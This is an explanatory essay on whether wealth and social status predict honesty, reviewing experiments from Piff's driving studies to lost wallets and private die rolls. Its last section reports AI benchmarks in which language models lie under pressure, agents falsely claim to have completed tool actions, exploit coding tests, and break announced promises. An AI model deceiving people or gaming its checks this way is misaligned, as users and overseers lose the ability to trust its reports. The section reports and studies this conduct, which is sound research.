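*Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known evidence for the second view. In the first of its seven studies, observers watched a crossroads in the San Francisco Bay Area with stop signs on all four roads. They rated the status of 274 cars from 1 to 5, based on make, age and appearance, and noted which drivers cut in front of others. About 12% did, and the odds of cutting in rose by about 40% with each step up the scale. In the second study, 35% of 152 drivers failed to stop for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, and the odds of failing to stop rose by about 50% with each step.

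In the online negotiation study, 108 adults imagined they were employers filling a job that would disappear in six months. They estimated how likely they were to admit this to a candidate who asked about job security, and the average answer was 62%. Participants also placed themselves on a ten-rung ladder, from the worst-off people in society to the best-off. Each higher rung was associated with an estimate about 4.6 percentage points lower.

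In the cheating study, 195 people recruited through Craigslist watched a computer "roll" a die five times. Reporting a higher total would improve their chances in a draw for a $50 voucher, and the researchers told them that nobody else could see their rolls. In fact everyone's rolls added up to 12, and only 31 people reported more. Each higher rung on the ladder was associated with an extra 0.22 points of overreporting, a correlation of roughly 0.15.

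In one of the studies, Piff and colleagues randomly assigned 129 students to compare themselves with people at either the very bottom or the very top of society, then offered them sweets from a jar meant for children in a nearby laboratory. Students who compared themselves with the bottom, and so felt relatively privileged, took 1.17 sweets on average, and the others took 0.60. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the other studies offer. But the students had permission to take sweets, and feeling privileged for a few minutes is very different from being rich.

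In the two remaining studies, people rated how likely they were to do various unethical things. Piff and colleagues also found that people higher on the ladder approved more of greed, and argued that this partly explained their conduct. In all seven studies, the researchers used cars, the ladder or the comparison exercise instead of measuring income or wealth.

### Statistical criticism and replications

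In five of the seven studies, the main test of social class gave a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05, just under the usual threshold for significance. This pattern looks suspicious because studies large enough to detect a real effect reliably would mostly produce much smaller p-values. *The problems are everywhere, once you know to look* (Gelman, 2016), a post on a statistician's blog, raises the possibility of unreported studies or of "forking paths", where researchers can choose among many reasonable analyses and settle on one that gives a significant result.

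The psychologist Gregory Francis calculated that there was only about a 2% chance of all seven studies succeeding. If the effect is real and each study has a 57% chance of detecting it, for example, all seven will succeed only about 2% of the time. Discover's *rich people may not be so unethical* reports that Piff and colleagues replied that they had found nothing untoward and that the calculation relied on debatable assumptions. The article adds that the effect could still be real but exaggerated.

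Attempts to replicate the driving studies have mostly failed to find the same effect. Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Social Status and Unethical Behavior*, ran new versions of both with larger samples and preregistered analysis plans, and found no sign that people of higher status behaved worse. *The relationship between social class and unethical and prosocial (traffic) behavior* (2023) reports a study of 374 drivers at a crossing in a small Austrian city, where 19% failed to stop and the status of the car made no significant difference. The margin of error around that estimate just reaches Piff's original figure, so the study alone doesn't refute Piff's. In a second study, 365 drivers in Innsbruck encountered a pedestrian where they had no legal duty to stop, and about half stopped, again regardless of the car's status.

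The Austrian paper also cites three studies that did find worse behaviour among people of higher class. The evidence for the explanation based on greed is also weak. FORRT's replication database entry, *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, lists four studies by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2017). They combined their results with the original ones and found no evidence that attitudes to greed altered the link between class and unethical behaviour.

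The largest test so far is by Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025), in *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*. They recruited 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India, and a journal accepted their plan before they collected the data. One task was Piff's negotiation, where his original result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24 between higher class and hiding the truth. They found −0.03 in the United States, France and Switzerland and −0.12 in India, so people of higher class were slightly less likely to hide the truth, though the Swiss figure was not statistically significant. The Indian figure is less certain because the researchers had doubts about the quality of those data.

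They also tested an earlier finding, from a study of 81 people, that higher-class people cheat for themselves while lower-class people cheat for others. It did not replicate in any of the four countries. The questions were hypothetical, so people could make themselves look good without giving anything up. But Piff's negotiation study had the same weakness, and the effect disappeared with a far larger sample.

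### The misdirected envelopes

If rich people return more money, it may only be because they need it less. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) separated need from willingness to return money in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*. They dressed as postal workers and put wrongly addressed envelopes through the doors of 360 homes in a Dutch city. Half were expensive houses, with an average household wealth of about €2.5 million, and half were cheap social housing, with an average of €27,000.

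The envelopes were semi-transparent, so people could see a postcard inside from a grandfather to his grandson Joost, with a gift of €5 or €20. Half of the envelopes held the gift as a banknote, and the other half as a bank transfer card, which was worthless to anyone but Joost. To return an envelope, people only had to drop it in a postbox.

| Contents | Returned by rich households | Returned by poor households |
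|---|---|---|
| Transfer card | 86% | 48% |
| Banknote | 77% | 28% |

Nobody could gain by keeping the card, so a need for money can't directly explain the 38-percentage-point gap in the first row. Need does seem to matter in the second row. Replacing the card with cash reduced returns by 20 points in poor households and by 9 points in rich ones, although the difference between these reductions was not statistically significant.

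Poverty can also make people less likely to do small favours that cost no money. The share of envelopes returned by poor households fell by about 8 percentage points with each week after payday, while the share returned by rich households did not fall. After adjusting for this and for the distance to a postbox, Andreoni and colleagues still estimated a gap of 31 percentage points between rich and poor households for envelopes with cards.

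The researchers tested several other explanations. The post was reliable, since 84 of 85 correctly addressed envelopes arrived. Poor households might have thought Joost was better off than they were, so the researchers wrote a new postcard in which he was waiting for social housing and struggling to pay his bills. The return rate rose only to 53%, an increase that could be due to chance.

In another test, the researchers offered households €20 to post an envelope. Poor households posted 60% of these and rich households 69%. Poor households were more likely to post an envelope for the payment than to return Joost's card, while rich households were less likely. Andreoni and colleagues take this as evidence that practical obstacles don't explain the original gap. But 40% of poor households did not post an envelope even for €20, a sum that should have mattered to them. Some may have distrusted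 the offer. Others may have had too much else to deal with, in which case their failure to return Joost's card is weak evidence that they were indifferent to him.

The study compares only very rich and very poor households in one city. Failing to forward a card is also unhelpful rather than dishonest, though keeping the cash is more like the grain trader keeping a second payment. Even so, the result counts against the view that rich people are honest only for show, because households that returned an envelope had no reason to think anyone would find out they had done so. People might have wanted to impress their own families, but the estimated gap was still 22 points among people living alone, although this estimate is less certain because there were fewer of them.

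### Large surveys

The surveys cover far more people but less telling behaviour. Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015), in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior*, found no sign under any condition they examined that people of higher class were less prosocial, meaning less inclined to help others. According to Cremieux's *Are the Rich Antisocial and the Poor Emotionally Intelligent?*, a polemic against Piff's conclusions, the data included nearly 23,000 people in a German survey and more than 37,000 in an international one. People of higher class were more likely to give to charity and to volunteer.

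Korndörfer and colleagues also suggest why earlier statistics made the poor look more generous. Those statistics often left out households that gave nothing. Suppose 40 of 100 poor households give 5% of their income and 80 of 100 rich ones give 3%. Among givers, the poor give a larger share of their income, but across all households the poor give 2% on average and the rich 2.4%.

One American survey asked about everyday kindnesses, such as giving directions, lending tools and returning money to a cashier who had given too much change. The poorest people reported fewer of these kindnesses, but the richest reported hardly more than people in the middle. Honesty was only a small part of what the survey measured.

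In Germany, 1,421 people played a game like the one between Anna and Ben, with real money and sealed envelopes. Players of higher social class sent more to their partners and returned more when they were the second player. This is better evidence than a questionnaire, but a few euros still mattered less to the richer players.

*Social class and prosociality* (Wu et al., 2025) combined 471 studies from 60 societies, with 2.3 million participants. People of higher social class were slightly more helpful on average, with a correlation of 0.065. At that correlation, a person in the upper half by social class has about a 52% chance of being in the more helpful half.

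Even this may overstate how well the rich behave, because people usually reported their own good deeds. According to the *Supplemental Material for Social Class and Prosociality*, the correlation between social class and helpful behaviour was 0.104 when participants or people who knew them reported the behaviour, and 0.016, indistinguishable from zero, when researchers observed it. The rich households' lead of nearly 40 points in the envelope study is therefore unusual among studies that observed behaviour.

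The average may also hide effects that cancel out. Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2026), in *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*, reanalysed 245 of the studies. The link between higher class and helping was more positive when help cost money, and less positive when people dealt directly with the person in need. Either signalling or simple need would predict the first result. The second is harder for signalling theorists to explain, because someone who helps face to face has at least one witness. Stark and colleagues think working-class people are more used to relying on one another, and so feel more inclined to help someone in front of them.

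### Unpaid bagels

The economist Steven Levitt studied honesty in offices using the records of Paul Feldman, who delivered bagels around Washington and left a box for payment. In his 2006 paper, *White-Collar Crime Writ Small*, Levitt treated unpaid bagels as small-scale white-collar crime. Most people paid although nobody guarded the box. *Freakonomics*, the 2005 book Levitt wrote with Stephen Dubner, adds that people in small offices paid more reliably than people in large ones. This fits the reputation account, since colleagues in a small office are more likely to notice who takes a bagel, but they may also like one another more.

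Feldman came to believe that executives cheated more than their staff. He based this partly on one company whose executives worked on the top floor and whose sales, service and administrative employees worked on the two floors below. If he was right, being able to afford honesty easily isn't enough to make people honest, because an executive would hardly notice the price of a bagel.

But Feldman counted money by the box, so he couldn't tell who had failed to pay or what they earned. Executives may carry less change, or host more meetings at which visitors eat the bagels. Comparing floors in one company can't separate the effect of status from these other factors. It also doesn't test signalling, because nobody was watching people pay.

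### Wealth, income and education

Rich people also tend to have more schooling, better jobs and more orderly lives, any of which might affect their conduct. In *Social Class and (Un)Ethical Behavior*, Trautmann, van de Kuilen and Zeckhauser studied a large Dutch sample and found that the relationship between class and ethical behaviour, which they called "a complex mosaic", varied with how class was defined, for example by wealth or by education.

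For most purposes, the choice of measure of social class seems to matter little. Batruch and colleagues compared nine measures, including income, education, occupation and self-rated standing, and they usually gave results in the same direction. In the combined studies, helping correlated about equally with income (0.061) and education (0.072).

In laboratory studies of behaviour, the correlation was slightly higher for education (0.046) than for income (0.008), and only the correlation for education was statistically significant. *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour*, a field study of letters dropped in Australian suburbs, found a similar pattern. Letters were more likely to be returned from suburbs with better educated residents and higher-level occupations, while a suburb's economic resources had no consistent effect. The study compares suburbs, not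 individuals, so it can't show that the educated residents posted the letters.

These results, like Ruffle and Tobol's with civilians, give little support to the idea that money by itself makes people honest. Comparing lottery winners with people who bought losing tickets would be a better test, because chance would have decided who became rich, but none of these studies did anything like this.

### With and without an audience

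A link between wealth and honesty supports signalling theory only if it is stronger when other people can see. The combined studies hint at this pattern for helping, which had a correlation with class of 0.065 in public and 0.016 in private. In *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial*, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' account of the research, Wu (2025) reports that higher-class people may be somewhat more focused on how helping affects their reputations, but that only a few studies addressed the point. Those studies may also have differed in other ways, such as the kind of help they measured.

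Batruch and colleagues varied the audience directly by having participants divide ten raffle tickets between themselves and a stranger, once anonymously and once with their name and city attached. In all four countries, the difference between public and private giving was about the same for the most and least educated participants. The margins of error rule out a difference between these groups much larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, but the study could have missed a smaller one. A stranger on the internet who sees a participant's name is also a weak audience compared with a neighbour or a customer.

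Both comparisons concern generosity rather than honesty. No study appears to have measured the honesty of rich and poor people with and without an audience, so the signalling account's central prediction remains untested.

A variation on the envelope study could test whether rich people return money partly to signal wealth. Half of the envelopes could include a slip asking whoever forwards them to sign it, so that the grandfather can thank them. Posting a banknote can show that the sender is rich, but posting a card can't, because it takes a few minutes and no money. If rich people are signalling wealth, the slip should increase their returns of cash more than their returns of cards, and have less effect on poor households. If they only want to seem decent, it should increase both. If they return envelopes because the contents belong to Joost, it should make no difference.

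## What people do when they cannot be caught

Glaucon guessed that anyone wearing the ring of Gyges, which made its wearer invisible, would soon be stealing from the market. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi gave students a very mild form of this secrecy by having them report the roll of a die that only they could see. Most did not behave as Glaucon predicted. At most about a fifth lied as much as they could, and the rest were honest or lied only partly.

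Greater anonymity made little difference. Of the students who dropped their sealed envelopes into a box, 33% took all five francs, compared with 29% of those who left their envelopes on their desks, a gap that could easily be chance. Tripling the payments made no clear difference either. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also let 34 students choose a payment without reporting a die roll, and 29 took the full five francs. Most of the restraint in the main experiment therefore came from not wanting to lie, or to look like a liar, rather than from reluctance to take the full amount.

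Experience had a larger effect. By chance, 111 students took part twice, and the share claiming four or five francs rose from 52% to 77%. Some may have suspected a trick the first time and then learned that nothing happened to people who lied. But some students seem to have been honest both times. Among the 25 who claimed three francs or less on their second visit, first claims were spread about as evenly as honest rolls would be. Other honest students must have rolled a four or a five the second time, and after allowing for them, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate that at least 35% of the returning students were honest.

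### How much of the possible gain people take

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies in which 44,390 participants in 47 countries reported the result of a private die roll, coin toss or similar draw. To compare the studies, they used a scale on which a group scores 0% if its average claim matches what honest people would report, and 100% if everyone claims the maximum.

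On average, people took only 23% of what they could have gained by lying. If a die pays a dollar a point, honest people average $3.50, complete liars get $6, and the 23% average works out to about $4.10. The Swiss students took about 41% of the possible gain, and Ruffle and Tobol's soldiers took about 15%.

The amount at stake hardly affected what people reported, although the most they could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50. People who reported many times within one experiment claimed somewhat less than people who reported once. This seems to conflict with what the returning Swiss students did, but people who report repeatedly may claim less because a long run of sixes is harder to believe than a single six.

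*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) covered 565 experiments with about 44,000 choices and included two further tasks. In a sender–receiver game, one player knows which option pays the other more and sends a true or false message about it, much as in the quiz experiment on status. In a matrix task, people search grids of numbers for pairs that add up to ten, then report how many grids they solved.

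| Task | Share of possible gain taken | Share of people lying |
|---|---|---|
| Sender–receiver game | 51% | 51% |
| Coin toss | 31% | 30% |
| Die roll | 30% | 52% |
| Matrix task | 17% | 48% |

The 52% figure for die rolls is an upper estimate, because it comes from people who rolled the worst number and so had the most to gain by lying. Even so, liars in matrix tasks clearly claimed a smaller share of what they could have than liars in die-roll tasks. One likely reason is that a perfect score would have been hard to believe, since nobody actually solved every grid in 91% of the matrix experiments.

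Gerlach and colleagues found that larger rewards increased lying only in the sender–receiver game, at least in the 33 studies that randomly assigned people to different rewards. In that game, the rate of false messages was about one percentage point lower for each extra dollar that a lie cost the receiver. People therefore seem to weigh gain against harm when a lie has a definite victim, and to do so much less when the money comes from a research budget.

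People took a larger share of the possible gain in laboratories (36%) than in field experiments (26%), even after adjusting for differences in tasks and participants. We would expect the opposite if people were honest mainly to impress scientists. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, were about 11 percentage points more likely to lie than students. Many of them complete experiments every day, so they may have learned the same lesson as the returning Swiss students. Men lied slightly more often than women (42% against 38%), and younger people slightly more often than older people.

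These averages are uncertain. Gerlach and colleagues found signs of publication bias, and correcting for it would lower the average for die rolls and raise the one for sender–receiver games.

### Why people lie only partly

Someone who lies when they can't be caught might claim four francs instead of five for several reasons. They might find lying itself unpleasant, and more so the bigger the lie. They might want to seem honest, and a four looks less suspicious than a five. Or they might want to think well of themselves, and find a smaller lie easier to excuse.

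Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi explain why a simple direct cost of lying isn't enough to explain the claims. A student willing to exaggerate by at most two francs would claim four after rolling a two, but five after rolling a four. Because such students would also give up their real fours, claims of four should make up no more than a sixth of the total. In Zurich they made up 27%. Abeler and colleagues found too many claims of the second-highest result in nearly every experiment with six outcomes.

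Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 British students. In one, each student privately drew a chip marked £4 or £10 from an envelope of 50 and was paid the amount they reported. Some students had only five £10 chips in their envelopes, while others had 30. The researchers chose the group sizes so that about 131 people in each group should have drawn £4. In the group where £10 chips were rare, 80 people reported £4, so about 39% of those who drew £4 must have lied. In the group where £10 chips were common, only 43 reported £4, so about 67% must have lied.

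Reporting a £4 chip as a £10 one is the same lie in both groups, so a direct cost of lying can't explain the difference. But the groups differ in how a claim of £10 looks to other people. When £10 chips were rare, nearly four in five people who claimed to have one were lying, compared with fewer than a third when they were common. People seem more willing to lie when many others can honestly make the same claim.

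Another possibility is that people copy what they think others do. Abeler and colleagues tested this by asking students to imagine experiments in which few or many people claimed £10. The students' average guess about how many people had really claimed it was 41% after imagining few claims and 62% after imagining many, but they were no more likely to claim £10 themselves in the second case.

In another experiment, students drew a number from 1 to 10 and earned that many pounds. Some drew a real chip in private and wrote its number on a payment sheet. A computer drew and recorded a number for the others, who took their own payment from an envelope of pound coins. The experimenters could later compare the record with the coins missing from each desk, but they didn't know who had sat there. Students whose draws were recorded claimed much less than those who drew chips in private.

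This is compatible with the Swiss finding that greater anonymity made no difference, because in both Swiss versions nobody could tell whether a particular claim was false. In the British version, the experimenters would learn that somebody at a certain desk had lied, though they could never find out who. People apparently dislike having a lie exposed even when nobody can connect it to them. *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* also found that partial lying was more common when the experimenter couldn't see the true outcome, and when the highest outcome was less likely.

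Only two of the models that Abeler and colleagues considered fitted all their results, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to seem honest. They illustrate one of these with a simple formula for a die that pays 1 to 6:

value of a report = payment − 3 (if it is a lie) − θ × Λ

Λ is the proportion of liars among people who make a given report, and θ is how much a person minds being taken for a liar. If θ is spread evenly between 0 and 12, then in equilibrium 37% of people who report a six are lying, as are 15% of those who report a five.

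Someone who has rolled a one and claims a six gains 5 in payment but loses 3 for lying and 0.37θ for looking like a liar, a net gain of 2 − 0.37θ. Claiming a five brings a net gain of 1 − 0.15θ. People with a θ below about 4.5 therefore do best by claiming a six, those between 4.5 and 6.7 by claiming a five, and everyone else by telling the truth. The model therefore predicts that 38% claim a six, 18% claim a five and 44% tell the truth. Its predictions for all six numbers are close to the average of the experiments.

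The wish to think well of oneself is harder to test, and the evidence for it is weaker. People who roll a one and claim a five know they lied, so a smaller lie protects their self-image only if they partly deceive themselves. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi favoured the self-image explanation because making people anonymous to the experimenter made so little difference. Bašić and Quercia (2020) compared concern for self-image and social image directly in *The Influence of Self and Social Image Concerns on Lying*. Directing people's attention to themselves had no effect on how much they exaggerated, while making them more observable reduced it. People also lied less when thinking about an outside observer than when thinking about themselves, even though the observers had the same information in both cases.

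Self-image may still matter in some settings. The economist Daniel Sgroi reports that making people aware of their past dishonesty reduced later lying in tasks they did alone but increased it in competitive tasks.

### Giving to strangers in secret

Secrecy has reduced people's generosity more than their honesty. Economists measure generosity with the dictator game, in which one person receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. On average, people give away about 28% of the money, while a selfish player would give nothing. But the experimenter usually knows who gave what, so kindness may not be the only reason people give.

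*Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1994), by the economist Elizabeth Hoffman and her colleagues, reports an experiment in which nobody could tell how much each student gave away. Students took envelopes to the back of the room, most of them holding ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper. They kept as many bills as they liked and left a slip in place of each one. Every returned envelope was equally thick, and a few had held only paper from the start, so an envelope without money didn't prove that the student had been selfish. About two thirds of the students gave nothing, and fewer than one in ten gave $4 or more.

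Even these students knew that they were in an experiment about dividing money. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer avoided this in *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving* (2013). At bus stops in Las Vegas, a man who said he was in a hurry to leave town gave a waiting stranger $20 worth of casino chips. A second man, secretly working with him, stood nearby. Nobody shared any chips with the second man, even when the first had suggested that they could. People who were told that it was an experiment shared much as people do in laboratories.

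This is strong evidence that some of the generosity in dictator games is a response to being studied. It is weaker evidence about ethics, because most people see nothing wrong with keeping a gift. Someone who keeps a windfall hasn't lied, broken a promise or taken anything that belonged to the second man.

### The watching eyes effect

If people behave well out of a habit of acting as though someone might see them, even a picture of eyes might improve their conduct. Early experiments suggested that it did. In 2005, Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler found that people gave more in a dictator game when the computer screen displayed a pair of stylised eyes. A year later, Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts reported a similar effect in a university coffee room, where people paid for their drinks by putting money in an unguarded box. They alternated the picture above the price list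 each week between eyes and flowers. In the weeks with eyes, people paid nearly three times as much for the milk they used.

The coffee room had only a few dozen regular users and the study lasted ten weeks, so a handful of people could have changed the result. Larger studies often failed to find an effect. In *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (2017), Stefanie Northover and colleagues combined the research on generosity and found no overall effect on how much people gave or on whether they gave anything. The evidence on breaking rules is less clear. Keith Dear, Kevin Dutton and Elaine Fox (2019) combined 15 experiments on behaviour such as littering and theft, and found that pictures of eyes reduced such behaviour by about a third. However, 15 is a small number of experiments, and early successes in this field have not held up well.

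People may still care about being observed, even though the effect on generosity did not hold up. Students in Abeler and colleagues' experiment claimed less when a computer recorded their draws, because the record, unlike a poster, would reveal their lies.

### Lost wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), by Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal and colleagues, reports the largest field test of honesty, which used 17,303 supposedly lost wallets. Research assistants visited banks, hotels, museums, post offices and similar places in 355 cities in 40 countries. They handed a wallet to an employee at the counter, said they had found it outside, asked the employee to take care of it and left. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a shopping list, a key and business cards with the supposed owner's name and e-mail address. Some also held the equivalent of about $13 in local currency.

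Employees contacted the owners of 51% of the wallets with money and 40% of those without. If temptation were all that mattered, money would have lowered the rate, but it raised it in 38 of the 40 countries. The researchers also tried about $94 in the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, and the rate rose again.

| Contents | Owner contacted (three countries) |
|---|---|
| No money | 46% |
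| About $13 | 61% |
| About $94 | 72% |

Cohn and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is concern for the owner. To test it, they left the key out of some wallets, since a key is valuable to its owner and useless to anyone else. Employees were about 9 percentage points less likely to report these wallets. The second is that keeping a wallet feels more like stealing when it holds more money, as people in a survey said it did.

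If guilt in the honesty condition is a fixed amount, G, a person returns small sums in secret and keeps large ones. The wallet results suggest that guilt can grow with the sum and that, over the range tested, it grows faster than temptation. This can't continue indefinitely if everyone would keep a large enough sum, but the experiment didn't reach sums at which temptation exceeds guilt.

The chance of detection was low but not zero. A colleague might have seen the employee accept the wallet, or the person who handed it in might have come back. Fear of getting caught could increase with the sum, since an owner is more likely to search for a wallet with $94 in it than for one with no money. Cohn and colleagues looked for signs of this fear, such as more attempts to return wallets where there were security cameras or witnesses, and found little.

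Sending an e-mail is an imperfect measure of honesty. Critics pointed out that employees in some countries would be more likely to put the wallet aside until the owner came for it. When other researchers repeated the study in China and went back to check, most employees had kept the wallet safe, though far fewer had written to the owner. This makes the comparison between countries unreliable, but it doesn't explain why employees within the same country were more likely to write when the wallet contained money.

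### Which views survive secrecy

In private draws, people take about a quarter of what they could safely gain, but they would take all of it if they were honest only to protect their reputations. The reputation view could explain this only if people are honest out of habit, because they are used to being watched and don't adjust at once when the watching stops. The behaviour of the returning Swiss students gives some support to this explanation. But habit doesn't easily explain why so many of them stayed honest on their second visit, or why people returned more wallets when keeping them was worth more.

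Signalling theory can explain some public honesty, but it explains little about these results, because a private act can't signal anything. If signalling were the main source of honesty, people should be much less honest in private than these results show.

A minority of people, perhaps a third of the Swiss students, behaved as if their conscience had ruled out cheating. Most people lied more when a false claim looked plausible and less when it would come to light, neither of which would have mattered to someone who did not consider cheating. Their honesty doesn't seem to be automatic either. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* combined experiments in which researchers pushed people to rely on intuition, for example by giving them little time. This raised the odds of lying by almost half when the only victim was abstract, such as a research budget, but had no significant effect when a lie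 would hurt a particular person.

The grain trader's second payment has a particular victim and plainly belongs to someone else, so it resembles a lost wallet more than a die roll. The evidence therefore gives the customer more reason for hope than a theory based on detection would. But the sums in these experiments were at most about $100, so the results may not hold when the stakes are as large as the kingdom Gyges could gain.

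## Are more capable AI systems more honest?

Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied about a private die roll. Researchers can get closer with an AI system, because they can ask it the same question many times, with and without a reason to lie, and compare the answers. They can also retrain the system and see whether its behaviour changes, which they can't do with a person.

### Separating honesty from accuracy

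A language model can say something false without lying. It may name Sydney as the capital of Australia, for example, because it learned the wrong answer. Developers have often measured honesty with benchmarks such as TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A model can score higher on these benchmarks just by knowing more.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) presents its results as a transition in how capability relates to truthfulness. Among eight small models from one family, those that did better on a reasoning benchmark did worse on TruthfulQA, with a correlation of −0.99. Among larger models from several families, the correlation was above 0.78. But the better small models may only have been better at repeating popular mistakes, and the large ones may have known enough to avoid them. Both patterns could occur without any model contradicting what it had learned.

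Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, introduced a test that separates the two. They define lying as making a statement one believes to be false, with the intention that someone else will believe it. Their 1,500 examples work like this:

1. The researchers give the model a task in which the truth is inconvenient, such as drafting a press statement.
2. They ask about the same fact neutrally, three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no.
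3. A second language model works out what each response asserts, if anything.
4. A program compares the statement under pressure with the neutral answers, and counts a contradiction as a lie.

"Belief" here means only the answer that a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards a different one. In one example, reproduced in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model has information that a product contains harmful substances but tells a customer that the product is healthy. Instead of testing separately for intent, Ren and colleagues chose situations in which the false statement could plausibly deceive somebody. A model that lies in the test may therefore be doing what it understands its instructions to require.

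Under this pressure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27% of cases and Grok 2 in 63%, with eight other well-known models in between. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

The second figure may exaggerate the problem, because a model can't lie in this test unless it has a consistent belief about the fact in question. Suppose a small model has beliefs on 50% of the facts and lies on 60% of those, while a large model has beliefs on 90% and lies on 50% of those. The small model lies in 30% of all cases and the large one in 45%, even though the large one lies less often when it has a belief.

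Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) avoids this problem with a version of the test that counts only cases where the model has a clear belief and makes a clear statement. The 18 models tested had honesty scores from 45% to 94%, and more capable models still did not reliably score higher.

### Deception by AI agents

In *DECEPEVAL*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested nine more recent models as agents that carry out tasks with tools such as file search. They wrote 1,532 tasks in two versions, a routine, neutral one and one with an added inducement: a threat, a reward, a gap in the checks on the agent's work, or a demand that conflicted with honest reporting. The agent always had the relevant facts, so the researchers did not need to elicit its beliefs. For example, they counted it as deception if the agent claimed to have downloaded a file after a tool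 reported that the file did not exist.

The inducements raised deception rates by an average of 42 percentage points. Good behaviour in the neutral version was a poor predictor of good behaviour with an inducement. For example, in long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived 3% of the time without an inducement and almost always with one.

Xu and colleagues then compared each model's deception rate with its score on an independent benchmark for similar work. Stronger models generally deceived less in tool use but showed a weak tendency to deceive more in coding. In long tasks, most deception rates were too close to 100% to show much difference by capability. The table gives deception rates with an inducement for models from three companies, listing each company's lighter models first. The Claude and GPT models roughly follow this split between tool use and coding, but DeepSeek's two models show the reverse.

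| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 28% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36% | 68% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 64% | 83% |
| GPT 5.6-Terra | 46% | 27% | 85% |
| GPT 5.6-Sol | 37% | 32% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 78% | 44% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 81% | 22% | 99% |

Claude Opus 5 deceived about half as often as Claude Haiku 4.5 in tool use but more than twice as often in coding. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 may account for much of the coding trend, since no other model exceeded 44%. Capability may also matter differently in coding because deception there includes exploiting the tests meant to check the work, which a weak programmer may not see how to do.

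Deception was least common in software engineering (37%) and exceeded 70% in medicine, law and finance. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because software tests expose false claims, whereas checking a medical or legal report means reconstructing the evidence. This fits the reputation view, which predicts less deception where detection is more likely, but the fields differ in many other ways that could also explain the gap.

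In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), nine models played games where they publicly announced a move and then chose one, and on average they broke 57% of their promises. Qwen3-235B broke 57% and the much smaller Qwen3-30B only 29%, while GPT-5 (64%) fell between its two smaller versions (67% and 56%). The instructions told the models to maximise their own outcomes, so a more capable model might break more promises because it is better at following instructions.

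### Honesty without pressure

An AI system can also mislead people without an incentive to, by answering confidently when it should admit that it doesn't know. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) tested this for the City of Amsterdam, which wanted to know which models suited government work in Dutch. The study gave more than 30 models 530 prompts that a model should not simply answer, for example because the question rested on a false premise or left out necessary information. The honesty score was the share of prompts on which the model acknowledged the problem.

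GPT-5 scored highest for factual accuracy (0.76) and lowest for honesty (0.14), while the older GPT-4o scored 0.43 for honesty. Across all the models, however, the more accurate ones were slightly more honest. Samson and colleagues suggest that recent training favours confidence because it rewards answers that seem helpful. They also turned reasoning off or down as far as each model allowed, which may have put GPT-5 at a disadvantage. A model that accepts a false premise has not necessarily contradicted its beliefs, so a low score here is not evidence of lying in the sense that MASK measures.

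Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, asked 14 models 3,000 questions on subjects such as invented institutions, events after the models' training, and figures the researchers had deleted from a document. Models scored higher for withholding answers, avoiding confident falsehoods, and stating confidence that matched how often they were right. Scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, and Claude models took the top four places.

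All 14 models did almost perfectly on a separate test of finding facts in a document. GPT-5.4-mini answered all 259 questions correctly but came twelfth for honesty. Claude 3 Haiku, a much older model, also got them all right and came fourth. The reading test was too easy to rank the models by capability, so it shows only that poor reading doesn't explain the low honesty scores. A model that refused too many questions in general could do well on much of the honesty benchmark.

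In all four pairs that Şenol and colleagues could compare, the newer model scored higher than its predecessor, by 0.05 on average. Four pairs are too few for statistical significance, even when all the differences are in the same direction. But the result is a reason not to conclude from GPT-5's performance in Dutch that newer models generally admit less.

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du et al., 2025) tested 16 models for deception on ordinary logic problems. The researchers gave each model a shuffled list of facts about who could contact whom, and asked whether one person could reach another through the chain. In some problems a link was missing, so the right answer was no. They then asked about a shorter stretch of the chain with the same gap. If a model got the long question wrong and the short one right, they treated the short answer as its belief and the long answer as a possible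 deception. They also measured whether a model's errors consistently favoured completing chains or breaking them, since random guesses would favour neither.

Both signs of deception became more common as the chains grew. Stronger models began to contradict themselves in chains of about 20 people, and the weaker phi-4 in chains of five. The scores were generally lower in newer and larger models, with exceptions such as GPT-4.1, whose errors were more one-sided than GPT-4o's.

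Wu and colleagues accept that neither measure alone establishes deception, but regard high scores on both as strong evidence of it. However, a model that loses track of a long list and assumes the chain is complete could score high on both without deception, because it would make errors in one direction and still get the short question right. The falling trend may therefore reflect better reasoning more than greater honesty.

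### Does more reasoning help?

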